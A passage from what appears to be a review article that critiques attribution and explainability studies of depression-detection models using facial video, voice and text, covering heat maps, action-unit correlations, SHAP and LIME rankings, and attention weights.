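An attribution can be less reliable if it is only used to form hypotheses, because a hypothesis is allowed to be wrong. Moreno and colleagues describe their facial-expression results as hypotheses for later research to validate. Testing a hypothesis requires evidence other than the attribution map that suggested it, such as new recordings, independently trained models or an experiment that removes the cue. If a map suggests that long pauses raise a model's score, a researcher can shorten the pauses and leave the words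 unchanged. A drop in the score would support the hypothesis about that model, but another equally accurate model might not use pauses at all.

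## Attribution studies of facial video

Researchers need the original video to draw a heat map over a face, and few datasets include it. *Explainable Depression Assessment from Face Videos by Weakly Supervised Learning* (Liao, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes AVEC 2013 and AVEC 2014 as the only publicly accessible datasets with both raw facial video and rigorous depression labels. Both contain recordings of German speakers and come from the same series of competitions. Heat maps by different research groups therefore mostly describe networks trained on similar recordings, and a peculiarity of those recordings could affect all the heat maps.

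### The eye region in still images

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Visually Interpretable Representation Learning for Depression Recognition from Facial Images*, introduced DepressNet, an early network with a built-in heat map. Their paper first appeared online in 2018. DepressNet estimates severity from a single image. Its last convolutional layer produces grids *A*ᵏ, like those in Grad-CAM, and the network averages each grid over its *Z* cells before the final weighted sum. The score of such a network is therefore an average over cells, plus a constant:

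score = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ *m*ᵢⱼ + *b*, where *m*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ *w*ₖ*A*ᵏᵢⱼ

The values *m*ᵢⱼ are drawn over the face to form a "depression activation map". Like a Grad-CAM map, it shows locations only approximately. According to Moreno and colleagues' summary, the maps showed that the eye region was most indicative of severity but left it unclear which movements were involved.

Later designers added a separate component for the eye region to their networks. De Melo, Granger and Hadid (2019), in *Combining global and local convolutional 3D networks for detecting depression*, paired a network for the whole face with one for the eyes alone. *Depression Screening Method Driven by Global-Local Feature Fusion* describes a more recent model that also has an eye branch, and its heat maps shift when something covers part of the face. A bright eye region in such a model's heat map only weakly confirms the original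 finding, because the designers had already chosen to give the eyes extra attention.

Liao and colleagues review studies of other face models. One set of maps highlighted the eyes and cheeks, and another highlighted the eyes and eyebrows. From a third set, researchers named blinks, drooping mouths and twitching cheeks. Together, these findings cover most of the face. Still images are also limited because, as Song and colleagues point out, a depressed and a non-depressed person can look the same in any one frame.

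### Expresso-AI's video network

Moreno and colleagues designed Expresso-AI to explain a network that processes video. Moreno described the framework in an MIT master's thesis in February 2021. Moreno and colleagues presented the paper at a conference in September 2023, and it was posted online in 2026.

The researchers started with R(2+1)D, a 50-layer convolutional network that applies filters first within each image and then across time. It had already been trained to recognise human actions in two large video collections. They trained it further to predict BDI-II scores on two thirds of the AVEC 2014 videos and tested it on the remaining third, where its estimates were off by 6.6 points on average.

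Before training, software cropped a tight square around each face and skipped frames in which it could not detect a face reliably. For the attribution analysis, it took every 8th or 16th frame from video running at 30 frames per second and made clips of 16 frames, each 112 × 112 pixels. The network therefore received two to four images per second of video, and each clip covered roughly four to nine seconds. The estimate for a video was the average of the estimates for all its clips.

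DeepLIFT gave a number to every colour value of every pixel, which makes 602,112 numbers per clip. Moreno and colleagues added these up in three ways:

- Adding the three colours of each pixel produced a heat map for each frame.
- Adding all the pixels in a frame produced one number per frame, its relevance. A high value means that the frame raised the severity estimate.
- Adding the pixels around landmarks such as the mouth, nose, eyes and eyebrows produced a number for each region.

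In the heat maps, the forehead was brighter for people with moderate or severe depression than for those with minimal depression, while the mouth was brighter for those with minimal depression. Moreno and colleagues attribute the brighter forehead to frowning and eyebrow movements. They considered these observations too subjective and looked for a way to link a frame's relevance to a particular facial movement.

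### Matching frames to action units

OpenFace measured the action units in the same videos. For each clip and each action unit, Moreno and colleagues calculated Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings. Sixteen frames form 120 pairs. If *C* is the number of pairs in which the frame with more of the action unit also has the higher relevance, and *D* is the number in which it has the lower relevance, then, without ties,

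τ = (*C* − *D*) / 120

A τ of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, and −1 means they are opposite. If 90 pairs agree and 30 disagree, τ is 0.5. One clip is too short for a reliable result, so Moreno and colleagues averaged the values over many clips and compared people at different levels of severity.

AU9, wrinkling the nose, had the strongest positive correlation with relevance among people with severe depression and also appeared in the mild and moderate groups. AU4, lowering the brow, correlated with relevance in the moderate group. The strongest negative correlations were for AU6, raising the cheeks, and AU12, raising the lip corners, which together make a genuine-looking smile. Moreno and colleagues interpret AU4 as anger and AU9 as disgust, and conclude that the network had found links between expressions and severity that clinicians already knew.

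The result for smiles is more convincing. Clinical studies that Song and colleagues cite found less AU12 in people with severe depression, and the correlation is negative, as one would expect if smiles lowered the estimate. But a frame's relevance covers the whole image, so the network could have responded to the visible teeth, narrowed eyes or head movement that often accompany a smile. Editing the smile out of a frame while leaving the rest unchanged would be a more direct test.

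The interpretation of AU9 as disgust has less support. *MF-GCN* (2025) reports a study in which expressions of fear and sadness, as measured by an off-the-shelf emotion recogniser, increased with depression severity. It also cites earlier evidence that depression affects how well people recognise disgust more than how they express it. The recogniser makes errors, and the study compared people rather than explaining a depression classifier, but this evidence gives little reason to expect disgust to be the clearest facial sign of severe depression.

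Correlation within clips also misses any cue that stays constant. If someone never smiles, AU12 is zero in all 16 frames and has no correlation with anything, even if the network relies on the missing smile. Reduced expression, the best-known facial sign of depression, is largely a cue of this kind. OpenFace's calibration makes this worse by adjusting each person's measurements by their median expression, so a frown that lasts the whole video may register as a neutral face.

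Moreno and colleagues included only correctly predicted samples in the action-unit analysis. This is a reasonable way to find out which action units accompany correct predictions, but a poor way to find out which ones the network relies on. If nose wrinkling (AU9) raised the network's depression estimate for everyone, it would also cause errors for healthy people who wrinkle their noses, and leaving out those errors would make AU9 look more specific to depression than it is. The selection also shrinks a test set of only 100 videos, divided among four levels of severity, and clips from the same video are not independent observations.

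Moreno and colleagues ran no significance tests. OpenFace detects 18 action units, so testing each one in four groups would involve 72 correlations, of which three or four would probably pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. They call for a careful statistical analysis and warn that it might show their findings to be "self-validating". Picking the units that match the clinical literature from a long list would make the findings self-validating.

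### Regions of the face and the puzzle of the mouth

The analysis by region also found that attributions around the eyes correlated positively with moderate and severe depression and negatively with minimal and mild depression. Moreno and colleagues suggest gaze and blinking as reasons. Mouth attributions were high for depressed people whom the network classified correctly, but low for those whose severity it underestimated, and they suggest lively speech as a reason. Nose attributions were low for correctly classified people with little or no depression, but high for those whose severity it overestimated, for which they suggest nose wrinkling.

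All three patterns could arise from how DeepLIFT divides the difference between the predicted score and a reference score among the facial regions. Suppose the reference score is 15 and every region always receives a fifth of the difference. If the model predicts 35, the difference is 20 and the eyes receive +4. If it predicts 5, the difference is −10 and the eyes receive −2. The eyes then appear to distinguish severe from minimal depression, although they are no more important than any other region. Similarly, underestimating a person's severity lowers the mouth score, and overestimating it raises the nose score, because every region's score changes with the prediction. Comparing regions among people with the same predicted severity would remove this effect.

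Another reason blinking is an unlikely explanation is that a blink usually lasts a fraction of a second, so at two to four images per second many blinks would fall between frames. The network could detect closed eyes in a single image, but it would have difficulty measuring how often someone blinked.

The mouth seems to produce contradictory results. It was brighter in heat maps of people with minimal depression, yet its regional attributions were high in people with moderate and severe depression. The two analyses use different scales, however. The heat maps show absolute values, so a pixel that strongly lowered the estimate is as bright as one that strongly raised it, and the brightness is scaled separately for each clip. A made-up example shows how both results can be true:

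| | Mouth | Forehead | Brightness of mouth relative to forehead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal depression | −6 | −2 | 3 times as bright |
| Severe depression | +4 | +8 | half as bright |

The mouth is relatively brighter in the person with minimal depression, but its signed score is higher in the person with severe depression. This would also fit the action-unit results, since a smile could account for the −6. Moreno and colleagues do not state whether their regional scores have signs. If the scores are unsigned, scaling each clip separately could still explain the difference, because a severe case might have larger attributions everywhere. The heat maps are also selected examples and may not be typical. Publishing the signed maps would settle the question.

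### Headsets and microphones

The most worrying finding for anyone who wants to use the network is that the heat maps highlight headsets and microphones. If Moreno and colleagues are right that biased training data caused this, the network had learned a shortcut, a regularity that predicts the label in one dataset without being a sign of depression.

The maps alone do not establish this, because they show absolute values, and a bright headset could have raised or lowered the estimate. Moreno and colleagues do not report whether covering the equipment lowered the estimates, or how many people at each level of severity wore headsets, which could be counted in the 200 training videos.

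The regional analysis is not much help here because it discards attributions outside the facial landmarks. It may therefore miss a headband or an earpiece, and it would count a microphone in front of the lips as part of the mouth. Summing attributions over whole frames has the opposite drawback, because the relevance that Moreno and colleagues compared with smiles and frowns then includes attributions to the equipment.

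Tighter cropping might not solve the problem. The researchers' software had already cut a close square around each face, and it is difficult to crop out a microphone at someone's mouth without also cropping out the mouth.

### Choosing the moments that count

In 2026, Liao and colleagues built a model that identifies which moments in a video it used. It cuts the video into segments of 32 frames, about a second each, and joins neighbouring segments into pieces of 64 and 96 frames. The network estimates a severity category for each piece and the piece's relevance to that category. The top 20% of pieces go to a final predictor, and the model averages their scores to produce the estimate for the video.

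Only the selected pieces enter this average, so the highlights accurately record which moments the last step used. They don't show which behaviour mattered, because a highlighted second could contain a frown, a downward glance or a better view of a headset. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the highlights reflect the model's confidence and are not clinical markers validated by experts. During training, every segment receives the whole video's label, on the assumption that some part of the video must show the person's condition.

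Liao and colleagues checked whether retraining changed the result, which few studies of facial attributions do. They trained the model five times from different random starting points and compared the relevance scores for three videos. The average cosine similarities, where 1 means that two lists of scores are proportional, were 0.94, 0.98 and 0.91. These values show less agreement than they seem to, because two long lists of unrelated random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, and the similarity approaches 1 if the numbers vary little. They also took the scores after the first pass through the training data, although full training had 80 passes. Comparing the top 20% of moments across five fully trained models would be more informative.

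### Action units as inputs

The E-DAIC data include action units, so attributions can be linked directly to facial movements. Jin, Ye and Li (2025), in *Diagnosis of depression based on facial multimodal data*, trained a network on visual and audio features from the E-DAIC interviews. They divided each interview of more than 19,000 frames into blocks of 100 and calculated how much each type of input contributed to a prediction of depression. Action units contributed most, followed by head pose, audio and then gaze. Eight of the action units had the most influence.

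The table compares these with the units that Moreno and colleagues discuss.

| Action unit | Movement | Moreno and colleagues, AVEC 2014 | Jin and colleagues, E-DAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AU4 | Brow lowered | Positive, in moderate depression | High influence |
| AU5 | Upper eyelids raised | | High influence |
| AU6 | Cheeks raised | Negative | |
| AU9 | Nose wrinkled | Positive, highest in severe depression | |
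| AU12 | Lip corners pulled up | Negative | |
| AU14 | Lip corners tightened | | High influence |
| AU15 | Lip corners pulled down | | High influence |
| AU17 | Chin raised | | High influence |
| AU23 | Lips tightened | | High influence |
| AU26 | Jaw dropped | | High influence |
| AU45 | Blink | | High influence |

Only AU4 appears in both studies. Two random selections from OpenFace's 18 units, one of four and one of eight, would share about two units on average, so one shared unit is no evidence of agreement. AU9 and the smile units therefore still lack support from a second attribution study. The small overlap doesn't show that either study is wrong, because they differ in language, task, questionnaire, network and type of input.

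The last-place ranking of gaze is easier to reconcile with the eye region that DepressNet highlights. The pixels around the eyes also show brow movements, eyelid movements and blinks, which E-DAIC counts as action units (AU4, AU5 and AU45) rather than gaze.

It is hard to know how much weight to give Jin and colleagues' ranking. They do not name their attribution method or its reference input, or say whether the results describe one interview or an average of many. They report 219 participants, but their training (163), validation (56) and test (10) samples add up to 229. They also describe a network that processes video frames but note that E-DAIC provides extracted features instead of video, so it is unclear what the visual part of the network received.

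Even with these details, the list would not show whether the network responded to the presence of a movement or its absence. Jin and colleagues explain that higher values favour a prediction of depression, but in methods such as integrated gradients, a movement can receive a high value because the person made it less often than in the reference. The clinical studies that Song and colleagues cite found less AU15 and more AU14 in severe depression, so the attribution for AU15 agrees with them only if the absence of AU15 raised the score.

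### Facial expression or talking

Five of the eight units on Jin and colleagues' list, AU14, AU15, AU17, AU23 and AU26, involve the lips, chin or jaw, which all move when people talk. The jaw drops for an open vowel, and the lips close for a "p" or "b". Most of the time, a high value for AU26 during an interview probably means that the person is speaking, though it may also indicate surprise or a slack jaw.

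A network could use mouth movement to estimate how much someone talks and how long they pause, both of which are recognised signs of depression. The prediction might be good, but it would be a mistake to call the cue a facial expression. The comparison between face and voice would also be undermined, because a pause appears as silence in the audio and as a still mouth in the action units, and an attribution method has to divide the credit between the two. Action units could rank first partly because they carry information about speech.

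The same ambiguity affects Expresso-AI. Moreno and colleagues list talkativeness and an expressive mouth as signs of less severe depression, but their heat maps cannot separate the two. Comparing the two tasks in AVEC 2014 offers a way to separate them. In one, everyone reads the same fable, so differences in mouth movement should come mainly from pace and expression. In the other, people answer questions and choose how much to say. If the mouth influenced predictions only in the second task, the amount of speech would be the likelier explanation.

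Researchers could use the E-DAIC audio to separate the moments when participants speak from those when they listen, then recalculate the attributions for each. They could also train a network on the listening moments alone. If AU26 remained influential while participants listened silently, its influence would be hard to explain by speech.

This problem affects the upper-face units less because people don't use them to form words, but people do move their eyebrows for emphasis and tend to blink more in conversation than when reading. AU4, the only unit that both studies single out, is also ambiguous, because a lowered brow can accompany sadness, anger, or concentration on a difficult question or the text of a fable.

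## Attribution studies of the voice

For sound, heat maps usually cover a spectrogram, which is made by cutting a recording into short, overlapping windows and measuring the energy in each frequency band. *Toward Knowledge-Driven Speech-Based Models of Depression* (Feng and Chaspari, 2022) uses 32-millisecond windows that start every 8 milliseconds. Its 128 bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly like human hearing. With these settings, a quarter of a second of speech becomes a grid of 128 rows and 28 columns.

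The components of a voice overlap in frequency, whereas an eyebrow occupies its own pixels in an image. A voice with a pitch of 200 hertz also has energy at 400, 600, 800 and higher multiples, and the throat and mouth strengthen some of these frequencies and weaken others. The strengthened regions, called formants, distinguish one vowel from another. If an attribution map highlights a patch at 600 hertz, the network may have responded to the pitch, the vowel, the loudness or the microphone. A monotone is a lack of change in pitch over many seconds, so no single patch corresponds to it.

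According to *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* (2026), a systematic review of 30 studies, few recordings come with expert labels for features such as pauses and voice quality, so researchers have little to compare with the parts of a recording that attribution methods highlight.

### A network that first learns vowels

Feng and Chaspari tried to build a network whose parts had identifiable functions. Depression can slow the movements that produce speech, and earlier studies had found that depressed people's vowels were shorter and less distinct from one another. The researchers therefore trained a convolutional network to sort quarter-second pieces of the DAIC-WOZ interviews into six classes: five vowels and "not a vowel". A recurrent network then took the six scores for each piece, in order, and estimated whether the speaker was depressed.

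Feng and Chaspari used a version of LIME to find out which of the six scores mattered. It replaced some of the scores with random values and recorded how the estimate changed. Among the 35 people in the development set, the "not a vowel" score ranked fifth or sixth in importance for 19. The score for the vowel /u/ ranked first for 12 people, and the score for /a/ ranked first for nine. Feng and Chaspari conclude that vowels matter more than other sounds.

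This result is less definite than the class names suggest. Only 26% of the pieces the network labelled /u/ had that label in the reference data, so the influential /u/ score probably reflects a mixture of sounds. The six scores also carry overlapping information. The vowel scores should all be low during a silence, so the recurrent network could detect a pause without the "not a vowel" score. Pauses could therefore matter a great deal even though that score ranks low.

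### From groups of utterances to patches of sound

Feng and Chaspari (2022) describe a second version in *A knowledge-driven vowel-based approach of depression classification from speech using data augmentation*. It condenses each utterance, whatever its length, into 128 numbers taken from the vowel network. Another convolutional network processes these numbers for a group of 10, 21 or 42 consecutive utterances, and the system averages the estimates for all the groups. Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the depressed and non-depressed classes, was 0.64 with groups of 10, 0.65 with groups of 21 and 0.73 with groups of 42.

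The researchers also compared the estimates with ordinary acoustic measures. With groups of 21, the correlation was 0.38 for average pitch and −0.41 for loudness, so higher and quieter voices tended to receive higher estimates. Unlike a quiet voice, a high voice is not a recognised sign of depression. In these recordings, 16 of 45 women were depressed, compared with 14 of 63 men, and Feng and Chaspari suspect that the network had partly learned to detect gender. A simple way to check this would be to calculate the correlations separately for men and women.

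In *A Pilot Study on Clinician-AI Collaboration in Diagnosing Depression from Speech*, Feng and Chaspari (2024) added two kinds of Grad-CAM explanation to the 21-utterance version. They tested it with ten people, mostly psychology students, and showed the explanations to four of the ten. The first kind plots how much each utterance contributed to the estimate for its group, and users can click on an utterance to hear it. The second highlights regions of the utterance's spectrogram.

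The plot of utterances explains the depression estimate, but the spectrogram highlights explain the output of the vowel network, which had learned to tell vowels apart. A bright region may show only what led that network to classify a sound as "ah". To connect the region with depression, the researchers would have to trace the gradient from the depression estimate back through both networks to the spectrogram.

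A clinician who listens to an influential utterance about sleepless nights may also assume that the words raised the estimate, although the system learned from vowel sounds and has no transcript. *Robust and Explainable Depression Identification from Speech Using Vowel-Based Ensemble Learning Approaches* (Feng and Chaspari, 2024) describes another design, which trains a separate model for each PHQ-8 question. A clinician can then see which symptoms the system predicts, but not which sounds led to each prediction.

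### SHAP and LIME on named features

Using named measures as inputs avoids having to interpret a patch. In *Exploration of Perceptual Speech Features for Clinical Decision-Support in Mental Health Care*, Lyberatos, Dervakos and colleagues (2026) extracted 82 voice and language features, trained XGBoost on them, and then applied SHAP and LIME. XGBoost adds up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The table gives the results for depression on four datasets. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen depressed person scores higher than a randomly chosen non-depressed one, and 0.5 is chance.

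| Dataset | Label | AUC | Leading cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ (English) | PHQ-8 | 0.63 | Pausing, reduced pitch variability, lower intensity, unstable voice quality |
| ANDROIDS (Italian) | Psychiatrist's diagnosis | 0.876 | Emotional polarity, jitter and shimmer, vocal energy, coherence |
| EATD (Chinese) | Self-report scale | 0.734 | Less varied prosody, slower articulation, sad-sounding speech |
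| Patients at psychiatric intake | PHQ-9 of 15 or more | 0.63 | Emotional tone, vocabulary, sentence structure |

Shimmer, the counterpart of jitter, is a small irregularity in loudness from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next. Coherence measures how closely each sentence relates in meaning to the next.

The DAIC-WOZ cues closely match the clinical signs, but the model that used them performed poorly. Its accuracy was 0.66, while always answering "not depressed" would give an accuracy of 0.70 on the training and development sets (100 of 142 people). SHAP divides a model's output among its input features whether or not the output is correct, so a plausible list of cues is weak evidence of how well the model works. XGBoost's importance scores, SHAP and LIME gave consistent rankings, but all three describe the same model, so their agreement is not independent evidence about depression.

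In a different experiment, Lyberatos and colleagues trained models on one group of features at a time and averaged the AUC over all their datasets, including one on stress. Prosody, which covers pitch, loudness, pauses and rhythm, did best. Voice quality, which includes jitter and shimmer, did worst, although it had ranked among the leading cues on both DAIC-WOZ and ANDROIDS. It may help mainly in combination with other features, or the full model may have fitted noise in the voice-quality features.

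Long pauses also rank near the top for importance in *From Sparse Representations to Behavioral Insights for Multimodal Depression Assessment* (2026), a study of a model that relies mainly on audio. The study concludes that its model does not rely on "superficial correlations". An importance ranking cannot establish that, because pauses that predicted the label only because of a quirk in the dataset would rank just as high.

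### Why the cues change with the dataset

DAIC-WOZ and ANDROIDS differ in language, task, label and recording conditions, so comparing their lists of cues cannot show which difference matters. The label could have a large effect, because ANDROIDS compares psychiatric patients with healthy controls, whereas DAIC-WOZ divides people at a questionnaire score of 10, and many score close to 10. Task could matter too, because Lyberatos and colleagues combined reading and conversation in ANDROIDS, and a person reading aloud does not pause to think of an answer.

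The measuring tools may also behave differently across languages. The emotion recogniser was trained on English dialogues performed by actors, and the word-based sentiment tool VADER was designed for English, so with Italian speakers "emotional polarity" may partly measure something else. *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior* (2026), which tests speech models across languages, reports that emotional arousal, or how activated a speaker sounds, matters more for detecting depression than whether the emotion is positive or negative. Vocal energy, which is closer to arousal than to polarity, appears in the lists for both DAIC-WOZ and ANDROIDS.

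Some evidence suggests that changing only the speaking task has little effect on which features a model relies on. *Low-burden speech-based screening of depressive symptoms using ultra-short speech samples* (2026) compared SHAP rankings of 592 acoustic features across four speaking tasks and found correlations of about 0.96. Any two spontaneous tasks shared 15 to 18 of their 20 most important features, and the reading task shared 13 or 14 with each spontaneous task. The study interprets this as evidence that the model captured markers of depression rather than noise from the task. But the rankings would also be similar if the model had learned something else about the speakers, or about the microphone.

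The lists in the table may also differ by chance. Many vocal cues are correlated, so equally accurate models can rely on them to different degrees, as Models A and B did with pauses and slowness. Retraining on different samples from a single dataset would show how much the rankings vary when language and label stay the same. If they varied as much as the lists do, culture or diagnosis would not be needed to explain the differences.

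### Using explanations to choose features

Estevez, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection*, used SHAP and LIME to choose a model's input features. They measured timing, pitch, voice quality and the sound spectrum in E-DAIC and set aside 54 participants, a fifth of the total, for testing. Using the remaining participants, they selected 15 features with each of five methods: SHAP, LIME, statistical tests, the drop in accuracy after shuffling a feature, and random choice. They then trained three types of small model on each set of features.

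A neural network using the LIME features classified about 44 of the 54 people correctly (82%). Labelling everyone "not depressed" would have been correct for about two thirds of them. The same type of network using the SHAP features reached 67% accuracy, no better than with random features. Such a large gap would be surprising if both methods had reliably identified the most useful features.

The 82% is also the highest of 15 results on the same small test set, so luck probably contributed to it. Estevez and colleagues report a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, but this measures only the variation between random seeds. Testing a different 54 people could easily change the result by 10 points in either direction.

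Three significance checks accompany the result, and the best model passed them all:

- Estevez and colleagues shuffled the labels and retrained the model many times, to see how often it did as well by chance.
- They compared models trained on participants' voices with models trained on the voice of Ellie, the virtual interviewer.
- They tested whether depressed and non-depressed people received different scores.

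The comparison with Ellie's voice is a weak check, because models with random features also passed it while performing no better than always giving the same answer. The shuffling test is stricter, and the network with SHAP features failed it.

Estevez and colleagues checked fairness by comparing a model's error rate with the error rate from always giving the more common answer, so a score of 0 is perfect and 1 is no improvement. The best model scored 0.40 for men and 0.64 for women. It scored 0.83 for women aged 30 to 45, but there were only eight women in that group, and the researchers caution that such small groups may give misleading results.

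Estevez and colleagues call the selected features "highly interpretable", which is true of the top one, the delay before a person answers a question. But nine of the 15 are MFCCs or derived from them, and five of those nine are average rates of change, such as the average acceleration of the sixth coefficient. In an unbroken stretch of speech, rises and falls largely cancel, so these averages depend mostly on how the stretch begins and ends. They may reflect where the software cut the recording as much as the changes in articulation that the researchers propose.

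Three other features on the list describe pitch. Estevez and colleagues found that the data did not fit a simple account of depressed speech as monotonous. Lyberatos and colleagues, however, found that reduced pitch variability was a leading cue on DAIC-WOZ, which is part of E-DAIC. Different features and models can evidently lead to different conclusions about pitch even when the recordings overlap.

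Measuring more features does not solve the problem of naming the vocal cues involved. *Exploring Acoustic Correlates of Depression and Preliminary Screening Models* (Seok, Shin and Bae, 2025) measured 6,553 features in 52 Chinese speakers and found that several MFCC measures correlated best with PHQ-9 scores. More than 300 of the features would pass an uncorrected 5% significance threshold by chance, and a clinician could not hear most of the 6,553.

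### Explaining a network with a simpler model

SHAP and LIME explain the model a researcher applies them to. In the studies by Lyberatos and Estevez, that model is small and has named inputs. The results apply to an end-to-end speech network only if both models respond to the same cues.

An explanation of one model may not apply to another with similar accuracy. Two binary classifiers that are each right for 80% of people can give different predictions for as many as 40%, if they make their mistakes on different people. Lyberatos and colleagues cite recurrent networks with higher F1 scores than their own XGBoost models on the DAIC-WOZ, ANDROIDS and EATD data, for example 0.83 against 0.77 on ANDROIDS. The studies may have tested on different people, but if the advantage is real, the networks used information that the XGBoost models missed, and an explanation of the XGBoost models leaves that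 information out.

*Leakage-Free Multimodal Depression Screening* (2026) uses a group of neural networks as its final system, but its SHAP and LIME results come from XGBoost models. It states that these results do not directly explain the final system, and uses them only to compare text, face and audio as sources of information. *Unified Acoustic Representations for Screening Neurological and Respiratory Pathologies from Voice* (2025), a study of other illnesses, draws a stronger conclusion from a separate model. It trains a small network on named features, explains it with SHAP, and treats the result as support for the clinical plausibility of what its main network learned. The small network shows that the named features can predict illness, but the main network could still rely on other features.

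A better stand-in would be trained to reproduce the speech network's scores instead of the depression labels. Researchers could measure how closely its scores match the network's for new speakers. They could also lengthen the pauses in a recording and check whether both scores change by the same amount. The altered recordings are needed because pairs like Models A and B give the same scores on every natural recording.

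Researchers can also look for named features inside the network. Nguyen, Fredouille and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Pathological Speech Assessment Model Know about Acoustic Features?*, measured how strongly the layers of a speech network correlate with eGeMAPS measures in recordings of people with oral and throat cancer. A similar study of depression could show that a network encodes loudness, although the network might not use it for its prediction.

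Some newer designs need no stand-in because they predict from named qualities of the voice. In *An Audio Language Model-Based Voice Concept Bottleneck Framework for Interpretable Health Assessment* (2026), one network rates these qualities and a classifier uses the ratings. Reduced pitch variability and slow tempo ranked highest by SHAP value among correctly classified speakers, but some speakers without depression had both. Leaving out misclassified people, as Moreno and colleagues also did with faces, hides the errors that such cues may cause.

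### Attribution inside speech networks

Large speech networks such as wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM learn from many hours of unlabelled speech, and researchers adapt them to tasks such as detecting depression. Attribution studies of the adapted models are scarce. Of the 30 studies in the systematic review, which covers work up to February 2025, only two predicted depression. One of them used wav2vec, and its explanation consisted of changing parts of the system and comparing performance. *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech* (2026) compares layers of WavLM and finds the best F1, 0.56, at layer 8 of 12. This result helps engineers choose a layer but does not identify a vocal cue.

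In *An interpretable speech foundation model for depression detection*, Deng, Luz and de la Fuente Garcia (2025) trained a transformer, a network built around attention, on spectrograms of long stretches of speech. They used its attention to find the moments most relevant to a prediction, then measured the acoustic features of those moments. Lower loudness and pitch emerged as signs of depression. This is an improvement on *Hierarchical attention interpretation* (2023), which highlighted sentences, words and spectrogram regions for one correctly classified person. But the measurements don't show which features of those moments the network used. People often become quieter and lower in pitch at the end of a sentence, so the network might have responded to sentence endings instead. Making the same recording louder and rerunning the model would test whether loudness itself matters.

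The highlights may also change if the model is retrained. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) trained wav2vec 2.0 nine times on each of several tasks, changing only the random seed. The models were at least 99% accurate and almost always gave the same answers. Shen and colleagues then compared the top 20% of attributions for every pair of models, where chance would produce an overlap of 20%. Integrated gradients, generally the most consistent of the four methods they tried, gave an overlap below 50% on most tasks, and adding up the attributions over longer stretches of sound did not help.

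Agreement was much better when the researchers removed whole words and the task was to recognise a spoken command, which depends on particular words. No attribution method was consistently reliable when the task was to identify a speaker or a speaker's gender. Shen and colleagues did not test depression, but many of its vocal signs are also spread over a whole recording. They also used silence as the reference input, which can understate the importance of pauses.

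Low agreement could mean that the attribution method is unstable or that the nine models use different cues to reach the same answers. Shen and colleagues assume that the models work alike, since they start from the same trained network and give nearly identical results. Either way, a heat map from a single trained model is a poor basis for naming the vocal cue that depression classifiers use.

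## Attribution studies of words, and reasons written by language models

A highlighted word is easier to interpret than a bright patch on a spectrogram because its meaning is plain. But a phrase such as "I can't sleep" looks like a good reason for a prediction whether or not it affected the score. Researchers usually explain predictions from text by examining the model's attention weights or by having a language model write out its reasons.

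### Attention over words and posts

Zogan, Razzak and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable depression detection with multi-aspect features using a hybrid deep learning model*, trained a classifier called MDHAN on the posts of 4,208 Twitter users. A recurrent network processes each tweet in both directions and produces a vector *h*ᵢⱼ for word *j* of tweet *i*. The model then calculates a number for the word:

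*e*ᵢⱼ = *q* · tanh(*W* *h*ᵢⱼ + *b*)

The higher this number, the larger the word's attention weight within the tweet. The vector *q* is learned during training, is the same for every word, and works like a template for an important word. The model adds up the weighted word vectors to get one vector per tweet, then weights the tweets in the same way. These weights rank a user's tweets and the words within each tweet. Zogan and colleagues treat the tweets with high weights as the likely explanation of why a user is depressed.

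The attention weights do not cover a separate branch of the model, which receives behavioural data such as posting times, the total number of tweets and how often the user names an antidepressant. The depressed users in the data had about 207 tweets each and the others about 659, so the number of tweets could help predict the label without appearing on any attention map. Zogan and colleagues also deleted common words before training, using a standard software package whose default list includes "I", "me" and "my". If they used that list, the map could not highlight these pronouns, which are the best-known linguistic marker of depression.

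Even for the words that remain, the weights are hard to interpret. By the time the model computes them, the recurrent network has mixed each word's vector with information from its neighbours. A high weight on "hurt" may really reflect the "not" before it. *Hierarchical attention interpretation* makes this objection to MDHAN and replaces the recurrent network with a transformer, in which all mixing between inputs happens through attention. It then combines the attention weights of all the layers. For one layer, let *A* be the table of weights between every pair of inputs and ∇*A* the gradient of the depression output with respect to each weight. The method computes

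*Ā* = average of (∇*A* ⊙ *A*)⁺ over the layer's parallel attention calculations

*R* ← *R* + *ĀR*

where ⊙ multiplies the tables entry by entry and ⁺ replaces negative values with zero. The relevance table *R* starts with each input relevant only to itself. After two layers, it contains the product *Ā*₂*Ā*₁, which follows indirect routes. If the final summary draws on sentence 3 with a strength of 0.5, and sentence 3 had earlier drawn on sentence 5 with a strength of 0.4, sentence 5 receives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 by that route.

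This improves on the weights of a single layer, but it drops negative values, as Grad-CAM does, so it can't show that a cheerful sentence lowered the estimate. The demonstration also covers only one YouTube video blog. The top sentences mentioned depression outright, and the highlighted words included "depression", "I", "myself" and "bad". Annotators had labelled the blogs, and hearing a speaker talk about being depressed presumably influenced them too.

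### Hiding the most attended answers

An interview has one label, although most of its answers may have nothing to do with depression. Multiple-instance learning deals with this by treating the interview as a "bag" of answers and learning from the bag's label. In the classic version, a bag is positive if at least one item in it is positive, so a model can do well by finding a single telling answer and ignoring the rest.

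Prakrankamanant, Watanabe and Chuangsuwanich (2025), in *Explainable Depression Detection using Masked Hard Instance Mining*, tried to prevent this. They started with a model that gives each part of an interview an attention weight and found that it concentrated on a few parts. It might, for example, pick out a mention of suicide and pass over a remark about poor sleep that a clinician would also want to know about. Their remedy has two phases:

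1. They train a first model in the usual way and record its attention weights.
2. They train a second model with some answers hidden. If *t* is 3, the software hides three answers chosen at random from the six that the first model weighted most heavily, along with a few from the rest.

The second model has to learn from what is left. When it makes predictions for new people, it receives the whole interview.

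They tested the method on interviews with 84 Thai patients, using scores on the Hamilton scale, a clinical depression rating. In models predicting the total score, attention did spread out, and its entropy, a measure of evenness, rose from 2.16 to 2.82. If the calculation used natural logarithms, this is like going from nine equally weighted sentences to 17. The effect on accuracy is less clear. One error measure fell from 3.54 to 3.15 and another rose from 2.47 to 2.52, but both changes are small compared with the variation between test groups.

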